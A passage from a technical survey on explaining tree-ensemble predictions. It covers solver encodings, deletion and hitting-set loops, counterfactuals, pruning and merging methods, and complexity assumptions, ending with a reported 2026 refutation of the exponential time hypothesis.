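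Such estimates can't prove that a set of features is a sufficient reason. Suppose a set leaves 40 yes-or-no features free and exactly one completion changes the prediction. The completion share is then 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰, and a sample of 18,445 completions will almost certainly miss the exception. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 3.3 trillion random draws, three times the number of completions. If all 18,445 draws keep the prediction, we can be 95 percent confident that the share is at least 99.98 percent. But a single draw that changes the prediction proves that the set is not sufficient.

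An error of 0.01 is also too large if the true value is 0.0001. For small values, the error should be at most a percentage of the value itself, such as 10 percent. Arenas and colleagues proved that no efficient randomized algorithm can guarantee a relative error below 100 percent for Shapley values of an OR of ANDs, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomized algorithms. Yet an efficient algorithm can approximate the number of solutions of such a formula to within any chosen percentage.

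A simple proof that Shapley values are hard to approximate adds a new feature y to a formula φ and explains φ ∨ y at an input with y = 1. If φ is a tautology, revealing y never changes the expected output, so y's Shapley value is 0. Otherwise the value is positive, because revealing y before any other feature raises the expected output to 1. An estimate with a relative error below 100 percent must be 0 if the true value is 0 and positive if it is positive, so it would show whether φ is a tautology.

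A longer proof extends the result to formulas whose terms contain at most two features and no negations. Each term corresponds to a tree with at most two tests, so the result also holds for votes of very small trees. Arenas and colleagues show that ranking features is also hard. Under similar assumptions, no efficient randomized algorithm can always decide which of two features has the smaller Shapley value, even for formulas without negations. In the three-tree example, sampling can show that features 3 and 4 have nearly equal values for the decision, but it can't prove that the values are exactly equal, no matter how many samples are drawn.

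## How do solvers explain forests of ordinary size?

Programs can usually explain the predictions of a forest of 100 trees in under a second, even though the forest has far too many combinations of leaves to list. They use general-purpose solvers for logical formulas or integer programs. To test whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, a solver looks for a single counterexample, an input that agrees with x on those features but gets a different prediction.

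### From a forest to a formula

Izza and Marques-Silva turn this search into a satisfiability problem. In the three-tree ensemble from the first section, each tree gets a variable vᵢ for its vote, and each path becomes a rule:

| Tree | Rules |
|---|---|
| T₁ = x₁ ∧ x₂ | x₁ ∧ x₂ → v₁; x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ → ¬v₁; ¬x₁ → ¬v₁ |
| T₂ = x₂ ∧ x₃ | x₂ ∧ x₃ → v₂; x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ → ¬v₂; ¬x₂ → ¬v₂ |
| T₃ = x₁ ∨ x₄ | x₁ → v₃; ¬x₁ ∧ x₄ → v₃; ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ → ¬v₃ |

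The prediction at 1111 is 1, so a counterexample can have at most one vote for 1. Three clauses express this: ¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂, ¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃ and ¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃. The program then adds the values of the fixed features and runs the solver.

To test the set {1, 2}, the solver adds x₁ = x₂ = 1. The rules then give v₁ = 1 and v₃ = 1, which contradicts the second clause, so the set is sufficient. To test {2, 3}, it adds x₂ = x₃ = 1. That gives v₂ = 1, so v₁ and v₃ must be 0. T₃ votes 0 only if x₁ = x₄ = 0, which gives the counterexample 0110.

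Both checks needed only forced deductions. SAT solvers, which are programs that test satisfiability, make all such deductions before they guess a value. When a guess leads to a contradiction, they add a clause that prevents the same mistake later.

For each numerical feature, the program first collects all the thresholds that the forest uses and creates one variable for each interval between them. In an example by Izza and Marques-Silva, a forest predicts heart disease, and its only threshold for weight is 75. The formula records only whether a patient weighs more than 75, so an explanation that includes a weight of 70 holds for any weight up to 75. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, reports such intervals instead of single values.

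The vote also needs a more compact encoding in a large forest. With 100 trees, writing one clause for every group of 50 would take about 10²⁹ clauses. Izza and Marques-Silva instead use a cardinality network, a circuit that counts votes using extra variables. Their largest formula had 44,523 variables and 88,696 clauses. With more than two classes, the solver can select which class beats the predicted one. Two counting constraints are then enough for any number of classes, one for classes that win ties against the predicted class and one for classes that lose them.

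### The deletion loop

A program finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason by starting with all features fixed and testing them one at a time. It frees a feature and runs the solver. If there is no counterexample, the feature stays free, and otherwise the program fixes it again. At 1111, the loop runs as follows:

| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
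| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | drop |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0011 | keep |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 0101 | keep |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 0110 | keep |

Many solvers can also report which fixed values they used to reach a contradiction, which can shorten the loop. With all four features fixed, for example, a solver might use only x₁ = x₂ = 1 to derive the two votes for 1. The program can then drop features 3 and 4 immediately.

The loop also works in reverse. The program starts with all features free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if a counterexample remains. The features left free form a subset-minimal contrastive reason.

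Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes more work than either loop. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hitting sets as the usual method. A solver-based program proposes a smallest set that meets every contrastive reason found so far. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program shrinks it to a new contrastive reason and proposes another set. The algorithm for a few trees instead lists all the contrastive reasons in advance.

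At 1111, the program first proposes the empty set and may find the contrastive reason {2}. It then proposes {2} and may find {1, 3}. Its next proposal could be {1, 2}, which has no counterexample. Any sufficient reason must contain feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 3, so {1, 2} is a minimum sufficient reason. The program reaches it without finding the remaining contrastive reason, {1, 4}. On other ensembles, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

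Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, allow features to have different costs and look for the lowest-cost sufficient reason. They replace the general-purpose solver with a checker designed for trees, which they report is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones.

### Boosted trees and summed scores

In a boosted-tree model, a counterexample has to change a sum of leaf values instead of a count of votes. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) encodes this as a MaxSAT problem, in which the solver must satisfy every hard clause and maximize the total weight of the other conditions it satisfies. Here the hard clauses describe the trees, and the weights are the leaf values.

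Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, give an example with a small XGBoost model that classifies irises. It has two trees for each of three species and predicts the species with the highest total score. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, setosa wins with a score of 0.72284. To check whether petal length alone is a sufficient reason, the program fixes it and computes how far each other species could get ahead:

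| Rival | Highest possible score | Highest possible lead over setosa |
|---|---|---|
| Versicolor | 0.64125 | −0.08159 |
| Virginica | −0.41645 | −1.13929 |

Both leads are negative, so petal length is sufficient on its own.

With K classes, a check can require K − 1 such optimizations. But the check doesn't require the exact maximum, since any input on which a rival class wins is a counterexample. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) therefore replace the optimization with a constraint on the weighted sum, so a SAT solver can stop at the first counterexample. They developed this encoding for ensembles of if-then rules.

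Other programs, such as the one in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), describe the leaf values directly in linear arithmetic. MaxSAT matched or outperformed earlier solver-based methods in the 2022 experiments. The 2026 work by Izza and colleagues uses one logical framework for majority votes, weighted votes and boosted trees, and can also find smallest explanations.

*Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2023) defines tree-specific explanations, which are faster to compute and don't need a solver. The sum of the trees' separate minimum scores for the predicted class must exceed the sum of their separate maximum scores for each rival class. The French computer science laboratory CRIL notes that a simple linear-time algorithm can compute these minimums and maximums. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*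 (2026) expresses the same test in a logic-programming language.

Like any such bound, the test can miss sufficient reasons, such as {3, 4} in the five-tree ensemble from the section on voting. Audemard and colleagues therefore start from a tree-specific explanation and shrink it further with exact checks. This saves time because the solver doesn't have to test features that the fast method has already removed.

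In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues developed a compromise for checking whether small changes to an input can change a prediction. Their algorithm divides the trees into groups, uses the clique translation to find the worst case within each group, and adds the results. Using larger groups takes longer but gives tighter bounds, ranging from the tree-by-tree bound with one tree per group to the exact answer with all the trees in one group.

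### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Someone whose loan application a model has rejected may want to know the cheapest change that would get it approved. Parmentier and Vidal used integer programming in 2021 to find such changes for tree ensembles. With yes-or-no features, one can write the problem with a 0/1 variable for each feature and each leaf:

- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1, so the program selects one leaf per tree.
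- A leaf variable can be 1 only if the features have the values on its path. For a path with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the constraints are y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂.
- The scores of the selected leaves add up to a total that gives the desired class.
- The objective, which the solver minimizes, is the total cost of the changed features.

A solver begins by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program. The linear program's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. In the earlier ensemble for the graph with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, changing the prediction at 0000 means choosing a vertex cover. The constraints imply x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1, so at least two features must change. Changing features 2 and 3 works, so the solver has proved that two is the minimum without trying any combinations.

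The bound can also be weak. If a graph has 20 nodes and every pair shares an edge, setting every feature to ½ satisfies the relaxed constraints with a total of 10, but the smallest vertex cover has 19 nodes. The solver has to close this gap by splitting the problem into cases and adding stronger constraints. For any triangle of nodes, for instance, the three edge constraints add up to 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The variables are whole numbers, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ must be at least 2.

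An optimal counterfactual is only one input, and it doesn't tell the applicant which other features have to stay the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) combines the two deletion loops to find these features. Its program first finds a contrastive reason and an input that shows the changed prediction. It then finds a sufficient reason, containing all the changed features, for the new input.

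In the three-tree example, the input 0011 has output 0, and changing x₂ gives 0111, which has output 1. The set {2, 3, 4} is a sufficient reason for the new prediction, so the explanation is that changing x₂ to 1 changes the outcome as long as x₃ and x₄ stay at 1, whatever the value of x₁. The contrastive reason in such an explanation is subset-minimal, but it may not be the smallest or require the least effort.

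### Running times and lengths

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their SAT encoding on 32 datasets with between 4 and 64 features. They trained forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, and ran the program on a dual-core laptop. The average time per explanation was below one second on all but three datasets. Here are seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Depth | Nodes in the forest | Features kept | Average time | Longest time |
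|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8,776 | 3 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 6 | 9,840 | 6 | 0.14 s | 2.13 s |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 5 | 2,614 | 36 | 0.09 s | 0.43 s |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 5 | 4,614 | 18 | 0.11 s | 0.50 s |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 6 | 10,176 | 8 | 1.15 s | 4.52 s |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 8 | 44,304 | 8 | 1.61 s | 6.91 s |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 5 | 6,198 | 35 | 2.78 s | 14.64 s |

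The deletion loop keeps a feature exactly when a check finds a counterexample, so the number of features kept equals the number of checks that found one. On 8,438 of 8,746 inputs, the program was faster than Anchor, a popular method that estimates explanations by sampling. Anchor took 14 times as long on average and gave no guarantee.

The newest measurements for boosted trees come from the 2026 study of counterfactuals. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. Their XGBoost models had 50 trees per class, so up to 550 trees, with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. The MaxSAT solver had five minutes per explanation and never ran out of time:

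| Explanation | Mean time | Median time | Mean length | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 1.53 s | 0.27 s | 9.0 features | 8 features |
| Contrastive reason | 0.78 s | 0.18 s | 2.0 features | 1 feature |
| Counterfactual with fixed features | 2.10 s | 0.50 s | 10.2 features | 8 features |

These times don't include building the formula, which happens once per dataset. On average, the counterfactuals left 58 percent of the features free to take any value. DiCE, a sampling method that returns a single changed input, was faster, with a median of 0.21 seconds. It changed 2.3 features on average, compared with 2.0 for the solver.

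Explanations look longer if one counts conditions instead of features, because a forest may test the same feature at many thresholds. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares three kinds of explanation for random forests in this way. A direct explanation contains all the conditions on the paths that the input follows:

| Dataset | Direct explanation | Sufficient reason | Anchor | Time for the sufficient reason |
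|---|---|---|---|---|
| cars | 21 conditions | 5 conditions | 2 conditions | 0.39 s |
| adult | 108 conditions | 19 conditions | 3 conditions | 0.81 s |
| compas | 147 conditions | 33 conditions | 3 conditions | 1.45 s |
| census | 242 conditions | 11 conditions | no result | 15.70 s |

On compas, Anchor's rules were right for 98 percent of the inputs they covered. The remaining 2 percent account for much of the difference in length, because a sufficient reason must rule out every exception.

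### Number and depth of trees

The theory predicts that the number of trees matters more than their size, but none of these experiments varies the two separately. Izza and Marques-Silva tried between 30 and 200 trees, but only to find the most accurate setting, and they report times for forests of 100 trees. Hu and colleagues state that solver-based methods often fail to scale as trees become more numerous and deeper, but they don't separate the two effects. A proper test would train forests on the same data, vary either the number of trees or their size while holding the other fixed, and record how long each check takes.

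Comparing datasets suggests that other properties matter at least as much. The forests for mofn-3-7-10 and magic have the same depth, the same number of trees and features, and similar numbers of nodes, but the longest run took about 100 times as long for magic. The formula for magic has ten times as many variables, mainly because numerical features with many thresholds need many interval variables. The number of classes also seems to matter, since the five datasets with the longest average runtimes all have at least ten classes.

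The bound m^k is astronomically large for every forest in the table, so it is a poor predictor of a solver's running time.

### Why hard problems often have fast runs

The hardness proofs leave open whether training ever produces forests that are hard to explain. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) listed tree ensembles among the models for which finding one explanation is hard in theory but efficient in practice. Other models in the survey were hard in practice too.

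Forced deductions probably account for much of the difference. Trees in a trained forest tend to test the same informative features, so fixing a few features decides many votes at once. Most trees also tend to agree on a typical input, so a counterexample has to change many of their votes. As a result, the solver can often find a contradiction after a few guesses. In the experiments by Izza and Marques-Silva, no single check took longer than about 3.3 seconds.

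One can also build forests that are too hard for an ordinary SAT solver. One example uses 16 pigeons and 15 holes, with a feature for each pigeon-hole pair that records whether that pigeon is in that hole. The formula "some pigeon has no hole, or some hole holds two pigeons" is always true, because there are more pigeons than holes. It has 240 features and 1,816 terms, so the usual construction turns it into a majority vote of 3,631 trees. Because the formula is always true, the empty set is a sufficient reason for every prediction.

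A person can see by counting that there are too many pigeons to give each its own hole, but standard SAT solvers rely on a proof method called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Methods that add and round linear inequalities can prove it in few steps, so a forest that is hard for one kind of solver may be easy for another.

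Solvers also struggle with realistic tasks such as finding every counterexample, which is much harder than finding one. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every input that gets a different prediction while changing as few features as possible. On the same XGBoost models, 428 of the 3,755 runs reached the five-minute limit. The completed runs listed a median of 19 such inputs, but one listed 17,697.

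Predictions on images are hard to explain because images have many features. Hu and colleagues found that the MaxSAT method needed more than 3,000 seconds on average to explain one prediction of a tree ensemble on the MNIST digit images. A standard MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the deletion loop may need 784 checks, each with up to nine optimizations, one for each other digit. With that many checks, an average of less than four seconds per check adds up to 3,000 seconds, or almost an hour. Because the method is this slow, Hu and colleagues propose replacing the trees with a smaller set of rules.

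## Can the ensemble be replaced by a model that is easier to explain?

A program can convert an ensemble into a simpler model and explain that model instead. It can remove some of the trees, merge them all into one tree or diagram, or train a new model that approximates the ensemble. If the new model predicts the same class as the ensemble on every possible input, it also has the same sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons, completion shares and Shapley values of the class, because these depend only on the predicted classes.

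Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can turn every forest into an equivalent single tree. Checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a single tree, so such a method would make the check easy for forests too. Exact conversion therefore moves the hard computation into a preparatory step, which a program has to do only once, however many predictions it then explains.

### Removing trees

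Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024), in *Free Lunch in the Forest*, developed a pruning method called FIPE that never changes a prediction. It keeps some of the trees, gives them new weights, and alternates between two steps:

1. A solver looks for as few trees as possible that, with suitable weights, reproduce the ensemble's predictions on a finite list of inputs.
2. A second solver looks for any input on which the pruned and the original ensemble disagree. If it finds one, the program adds it to the list and returns to step 1. If none exists, the two ensembles are equivalent.

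In the three-tree example, with T₁ = x₁ ∧ x₂, T₂ = x₂ ∧ x₃ and T₃ = x₁ ∨ x₄, no tree can go. Whichever one the program removes, the other two vote the same way on a pair of inputs that the ensemble puts in different classes:

| Tree removed | Inputs the other two can't tell apart | Ensemble's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 1100 and 1000 | 1 and 0 |
| T₂ | 0111 and 1011 | 1 and 0 |
| T₃ | 0111 and 0110 | 1 and 0 |

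Trained ensembles can contain many redundant trees. Emine and colleagues pruned AdaBoost ensembles, in which small trees cast weighted votes, on eleven datasets. Ensembles of 1,000 trees shrank to 79 on average, and test accuracy stayed at 85.7 percent. Three inexact pruning methods, required to keep as many trees as these pruned ensembles, agreed with the original on only 35 to 86 percent of test inputs.

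However, these trees had one split each, so the ensembles were additive models and most of their explanations were already easy to compute. Using one-split trees also explains some of the reduction, because a weighted vote of such trees over 12 yes-or-no features is a linear classifier with 12 weights and a constant, so 13 trees are always enough. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending with 12 such features, 13 trees remained whether the ensemble started with 50 or 1,000.

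Deeper trees are harder to remove. At depth 3, between 59 and 68 percent of 200 trees remained, depending on the training method. A random forest kept about 118 trees. With eight leaves per tree, this reduces the maximum number of leaf combinations from about 10¹⁸¹ to 10¹⁰⁷, which is still far too many to list.

Pruning can also change the raw score, even if it never changes the class. Suppose two of three voting trees are identical. The third can never change the outcome, so the program can remove it. For any features that only the third tree tests, the Shapley values for the vote count then drop to zero, while those for the class stay at zero.

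In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) preserve the score as well by replacing each tree with its smallest equivalent form and keeping its vote and weight. Finding that form is NP-hard in general but feasible for shallow trees. The method removed more than 15 percent of the leaves from many shallow AdaBoost ensembles. Interventional Shapley values of the score stay the same, but path-dependent ones may change because they depend on each tree's structure.

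### Allowing differences on unlikely inputs

An exact pruning method must preserve predictions even on impossible inputs. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) examined what limits pruning and found such inputs, including a person who had never married but whose household role was "wife", and another with both no prior offenses and more than three.

Their method requires the pruned ensemble to match the original's predictions only in a region of likely inputs. The user sets the minimum probability that a new input falls in that region. On 12 datasets, with 30 XGBoost trees of depth 2, the method removed 45 percent of the trees on average when the region had to cover 95 percent of new inputs, and 68 percent when it had to cover only 20 percent. Even with the smaller region, the pruned ensembles agreed with the originals on 99.15 percent of test inputs. Depth again limited how many trees could be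 removed. In a separate test with the smaller region, increasing the depth from 2 to 5 cut the share of trees removed from 67 to 34 percent and raised the average running time from 4 seconds to more than 15 minutes.

*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) adds new trees that can each replace several old ones, then prunes the ensemble. The pruned ensemble must make the same predictions as the original, but the method can exempt low-confidence inputs, for which the original scores its top two classes almost equally. For a forest of 100 trees trained on FICO, a credit dataset, 58 trees remained when every prediction had to match and 3 when low-confidence inputs were exempt. When both low-confidence and unusual inputs were exempt, forests of 100 depth-2 trees shrank to between two and six trees on all eleven datasets. Six such trees have at most 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of leaves, which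 a program can easily list. The conversion took between 6 seconds and seven and a half hours.

These exemptions can affect explanations. A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, including unlikely ones, so a set that is sufficient for the pruned ensemble may not be sufficient for the original. Exempting low-confidence predictions can also affect contrastive reasons, because the smallest change that reverses a decision often leads to an input just past the decision boundary, where the two ensembles are allowed to disagree.

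### Merging the trees into one

Merging a forest by attaching a copy of each tree to every leaf of the previous ones produces an equivalent tree, but usually not the smallest. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, find the smallest with dynamic programming. The thresholds in the forest divide the input space into cells on which the prediction is constant. For any block of cells, the algorithm works as follows:

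- If all the cells have the same class, the block needs only one leaf.
- Otherwise, the algorithm tries every possible split, finds the smallest tree for each of the two parts, and keeps the split with the best total.

It stores the answer for each block, because different sequences of splits can lead to the same block.

The three-tree ensemble computes x₂ ∧ (x₁ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)). The choice of the first test affects the number of leaves:

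| First test | Leaves needed if it is 0 | Leaves needed if it is 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| x₃ | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| x₄ | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Testing x₂ first is best, and continuing in the same way gives this tree:

- if x₂ = 0, output 0;
- else if x₁ = 1, output 1;
- else if x₃ = 0, output 0;
- else output x₄.

It has five leaves, while the three original trees have nine in total. No equivalent tree has fewer, because the prediction depends on all four features and a tree with four tests has five leaves.

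Finding the smallest tree equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard. The proof uses the construction from the section on voting, which turns a formula that is an AND of ORs into an ensemble. If the formula has no solution, the ensemble always outputs 0 and its smallest tree is a single leaf. Otherwise, the smallest tree has a leaf that outputs 1. Finding the smallest tree therefore shows whether the formula has a solution. Vidal and colleagues note that even checking whether a proposed tree matches the ensemble is hard, for the same reason.

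The smallest equivalent tree can also be enormous. Its depth is at most the sum of the original trees' depths, but its number of leaves can grow exponentially with depth. In the earlier example with 101 one-split trees, every equivalent tree has at least about 10²⁹ leaves.

Vidal and colleagues tested their algorithm on random forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of 3. These are averages over ten forests per dataset:

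| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest tree | After removing unused splits | Time to find the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 43 | 12 | 6 | 0.01 s |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 11 | 0.10 s |
| FICO | 47 | 39 | 12 | 0.23 s |
| Pima-Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 31 | 18 s |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 14 | 6 s |
| Breast-Cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 | 1,381 s |

The running time depended much more on the number of features than on the number of trees. There are 3ⁿ blocks for n yes-or-no features, since each feature can be fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left open. Four features give 81 blocks, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

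The fourth column shows the results after the program removes every split that has no training data on one side. This eliminates most of the leaves, so the larger trees mainly describe how the forest treats inputs unlike any in the training data. Average accuracy barely changed in these experiments, but the smaller trees no longer match the forest on every input, so their sufficient reasons may not hold for the forest.

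### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that different branches can lead to the same node, so it doesn't have to repeat identical subtrees. For the vote of 101 one-split trees, branches can share a node whenever they have the same number of 1s and the same number of 0s so far. Each count is between 0 and 50 until the outcome is certain, so 51 × 51 = 2,601 tests are enough.

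*Large Random Forests* (Gossen and Steffen, 2019) builds such a diagram by adding one tree at a time. Each endpoint of the diagram records how many votes each class has received. These counts are necessary because the winning class in each half of a forest doesn't always determine the overall winner. After adding the last tree, the program replaces the counts at each endpoint with the winning class and merges any parts of the diagram that have become identical.

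They also remove impossible paths, such as one that requires a petal to be both shorter than 2.45 cm and longer than 2.7 cm. Without this step, the diagrams became too large to build for forests of more than about 100 trees. When they included it, forests of 10,000 trees on six small datasets became diagrams of 11 to 3,760 nodes. The largest diagram replaced a forest that had about 5.5 million nodes. The diagrams can be this small because thousands of trees over a few features mostly repeat the same tests. On data with many features, the diagram may still grow exponentially.

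If the features are yes-or-no and no path tests the same one twice, the diagram is nearly as easy to explain as a tree of the same size. Checking a sufficient reason works as it does for a tree. Two other questions need a different method, because a diagram can have too many paths to go through one by one:

- To find the smallest contrastive reason, a program gives each branch that differs from the input a cost of 1 and finds the cheapest path to another class.
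- To compute a completion share, it works backwards from the endpoints and averages the shares of each node's two branches, or takes only the branch that agrees with the input if the feature is fixed.

Shapley values of the class can also be computed in polynomial time, because these diagrams are among the tractable circuits described in the section on Shapley values. Finding a minimum sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree. Forest GUMP, a web tool described in *Language-Driven Engineering* (2024), builds and displays these diagrams. Its example diagram for a forest that classifies irises has 12 nodes.

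### Approximate substitutes

If the replacement doesn't have to match the ensemble's predictions exactly, a program can label many inputs with those predictions and train a small tree or a set of rules on the labeled inputs. Vidal and colleagues trace this idea to Breiman and Shang (1996). Other methods start from the forest itself. Friedman and Popescu, for example, use a linear model to extract rules from it.

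Sagi and Rokach (2021), in *Approximating XGBoost with an interpretable decision tree*, build one tree from an existing ensemble. Their earlier method, *Explainable decision forest*, worked only for forests of independently trained trees, but the newer one also handles boosted trees. Both methods aim to preserve the ensemble's overall predictive performance, not each prediction. Suknaic (2021), in *Árvores BA aproximadas*, limited the single tree to depth 6 and came within 1 or 2 percent of the forest's average accuracy, depending on the algorithm.

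Models with similar accuracy can make different predictions. With two classes, a forest that is right 85 percent of the time and a tree that is right 84 percent of the time may disagree on 1 to 31 percent of inputs. In experiments by Emine and colleagues, one inexact pruning method reduced ensembles of 100 trees to 28, which lowered accuracy by about four percentage points but changed more than 12 percent of the predictions.

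Even very high agreement may not be enough for explanations. The rule g = x₁ ∧ x₂ agrees with the three-tree ensemble on fifteen of the sixteen inputs, all except 0111. At the input 1111, it gives these explanations:

| Question | Rule g | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Smallest contrastive reasons | {1} or {2} | {2} only |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 72/192 | 27/192 |
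| Shapley value of feature 2 | 72/192 | 83/192 |

A person who relied on the rule might change feature 1 and find that the ensemble's decision stayed the same.

The problem gets worse as reasons get longer. Suppose a substitute disagrees with the ensemble on a fraction ε of all yes-or-no inputs, and a set of s features is a sufficient reason for the substitute's prediction, which the ensemble shares. The completions of that set make up only 1/2^s of all inputs, and all the disagreements could be among them. The set's completion share for the ensemble is therefore only certain to be at least

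1 − 2^s · ε.

With 99 percent agreement, the bound is 92 percent for three features and 36 percent for six, and it gives no guarantee for seven. Agreement on a test set is even weaker evidence, because many completions look nothing like the test data.

A substitute can still suggest explanations, which can then be checked on the original ensemble. Checking a contrastive reason takes one run of the ensemble on the changed input. If the prediction changes, the reason is valid, though there may be a smaller one. Checking a sufficient reason takes one call to a solver, which has to rule out every counterexample.

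Another option is to make the decisions with the substitute itself. Its explanations are then exact, but it may not predict well enough. The same is true of an additive model trained from the start.

### When the preparation pays off

A conversion that takes C seconds and shortens each explanation from t to t′ seconds saves time after

C / (t − t′)

explanations. Suppose a solver can explain one of the Breast-Cancer forests in 0.05 seconds, and explaining the single tree takes almost no time. Finding the smallest tree takes 1,381 seconds, so it pays off after about 28,000 explanations. Vidal and colleagues also have a faster algorithm that still guarantees identical predictions but doesn't always find the smallest tree. On this dataset it took 1.14 seconds and produced trees with 48 percent more leaves, so it would pay off after 23 explanations.

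When a user needs only a few sufficient or contrastive reasons, running a solver on the original ensemble is usually better than converting it. The solver handles one input at a time, while the converted model must match the ensemble's output on every possible input. Retraining the ensemble also means repeating the conversion.

Converting the ensemble is more attractive for computing exact completion shares and Shapley values of the class, because the program has to count all the completions that keep the prediction rather than find one counterexample. Each count is quick on a merged tree or diagram of moderate size, so building one may be worthwhile even for a single prediction.

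## What do the results assume, and what if an assumption fails?

Nobody has proved that explaining a forest takes more than polynomial time. The reductions in the earlier sections hold without any assumption, so checking a sufficient reason for a forest is coNP-complete whether or not P = NP. An assumption is needed only to conclude from this that no fast algorithm exists. Different claims need different assumptions, and one of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

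| Claim about ensembles | Assumption | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm computes completion shares or Shapley values of the class | exact counting is not polynomial | open |
| No polynomial-time algorithm checks sufficient reasons or finds the smallest sufficient or contrastive ones | P ≠ NP | open |
| Finding a minimum sufficient reason is in a higher class for a forest than for one tree | NP ≠ coNP | open |
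| With k trees, the exponent of the running time has to grow with k | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |
| The running time has to be exponential | exponential time hypothesis (ETH) | false |

Some of these assumptions imply others. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for finding cliques would also be a fixed-parameter algorithm. P ≠ NP implies that exact counting cannot be done in polynomial time, because a program that counts solutions also shows whether there are any. The counting results therefore rest on the weakest assumption in the table.

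The third row assumes more than P ≠ NP. Its two classes, NP for one tree and Σ₂ᵖ for a forest, differ only if NP ≠ coNP, which a proof of P ≠ NP might not settle.

### P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial time

Bassan and colleagues describe ensembles as "(exponentially)" less interpretable than their base models. P ≠ NP is not enough to justify that word, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential:

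| Running time | Steps at n = 1,000 | Ruled out by P ≠ NP? |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10⁹ | yes |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 10³⁰ | no |
| 2^√n | about 3 × 10⁹ | no |
| 2^(n/√(log₂ n)) | about 10⁹⁵ | no |
| 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰¹ | no |

Researchers closed this gap using the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can decide in 2^(δn) time whether an AND of three-literal clauses with n variables has a solution. The construction in the section on small base models turns such formulas into votes of small trees, so under ETH, checking a sufficient reason also takes exponential time.

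### The exponential time hypothesis is false

On 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced that its models had disproved ETH. Anthropic independently released a similar algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both. For any fixed clause length, the algorithms count the solutions of a formula with n variables in

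2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

time. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is what refutes ETH.

OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version has (log log n)² in place of log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), which makes the bound slightly weaker but still refutes ETH. Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). According to *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026), Impagliazzo and Paturi joined an independent group studying the proof.

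Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the algorithm with the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). A program can't count the solutions of each clause and multiply, because both clauses contain x₂. The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. The count then becomes a polynomial in T, here 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause depends only on x₃, so the two clauses are independent. The first has three solutions and the second has one, so the count is 3 · 1 = 3. The slope at T = 1 is −2, so the value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the number of solutions of the original formula.

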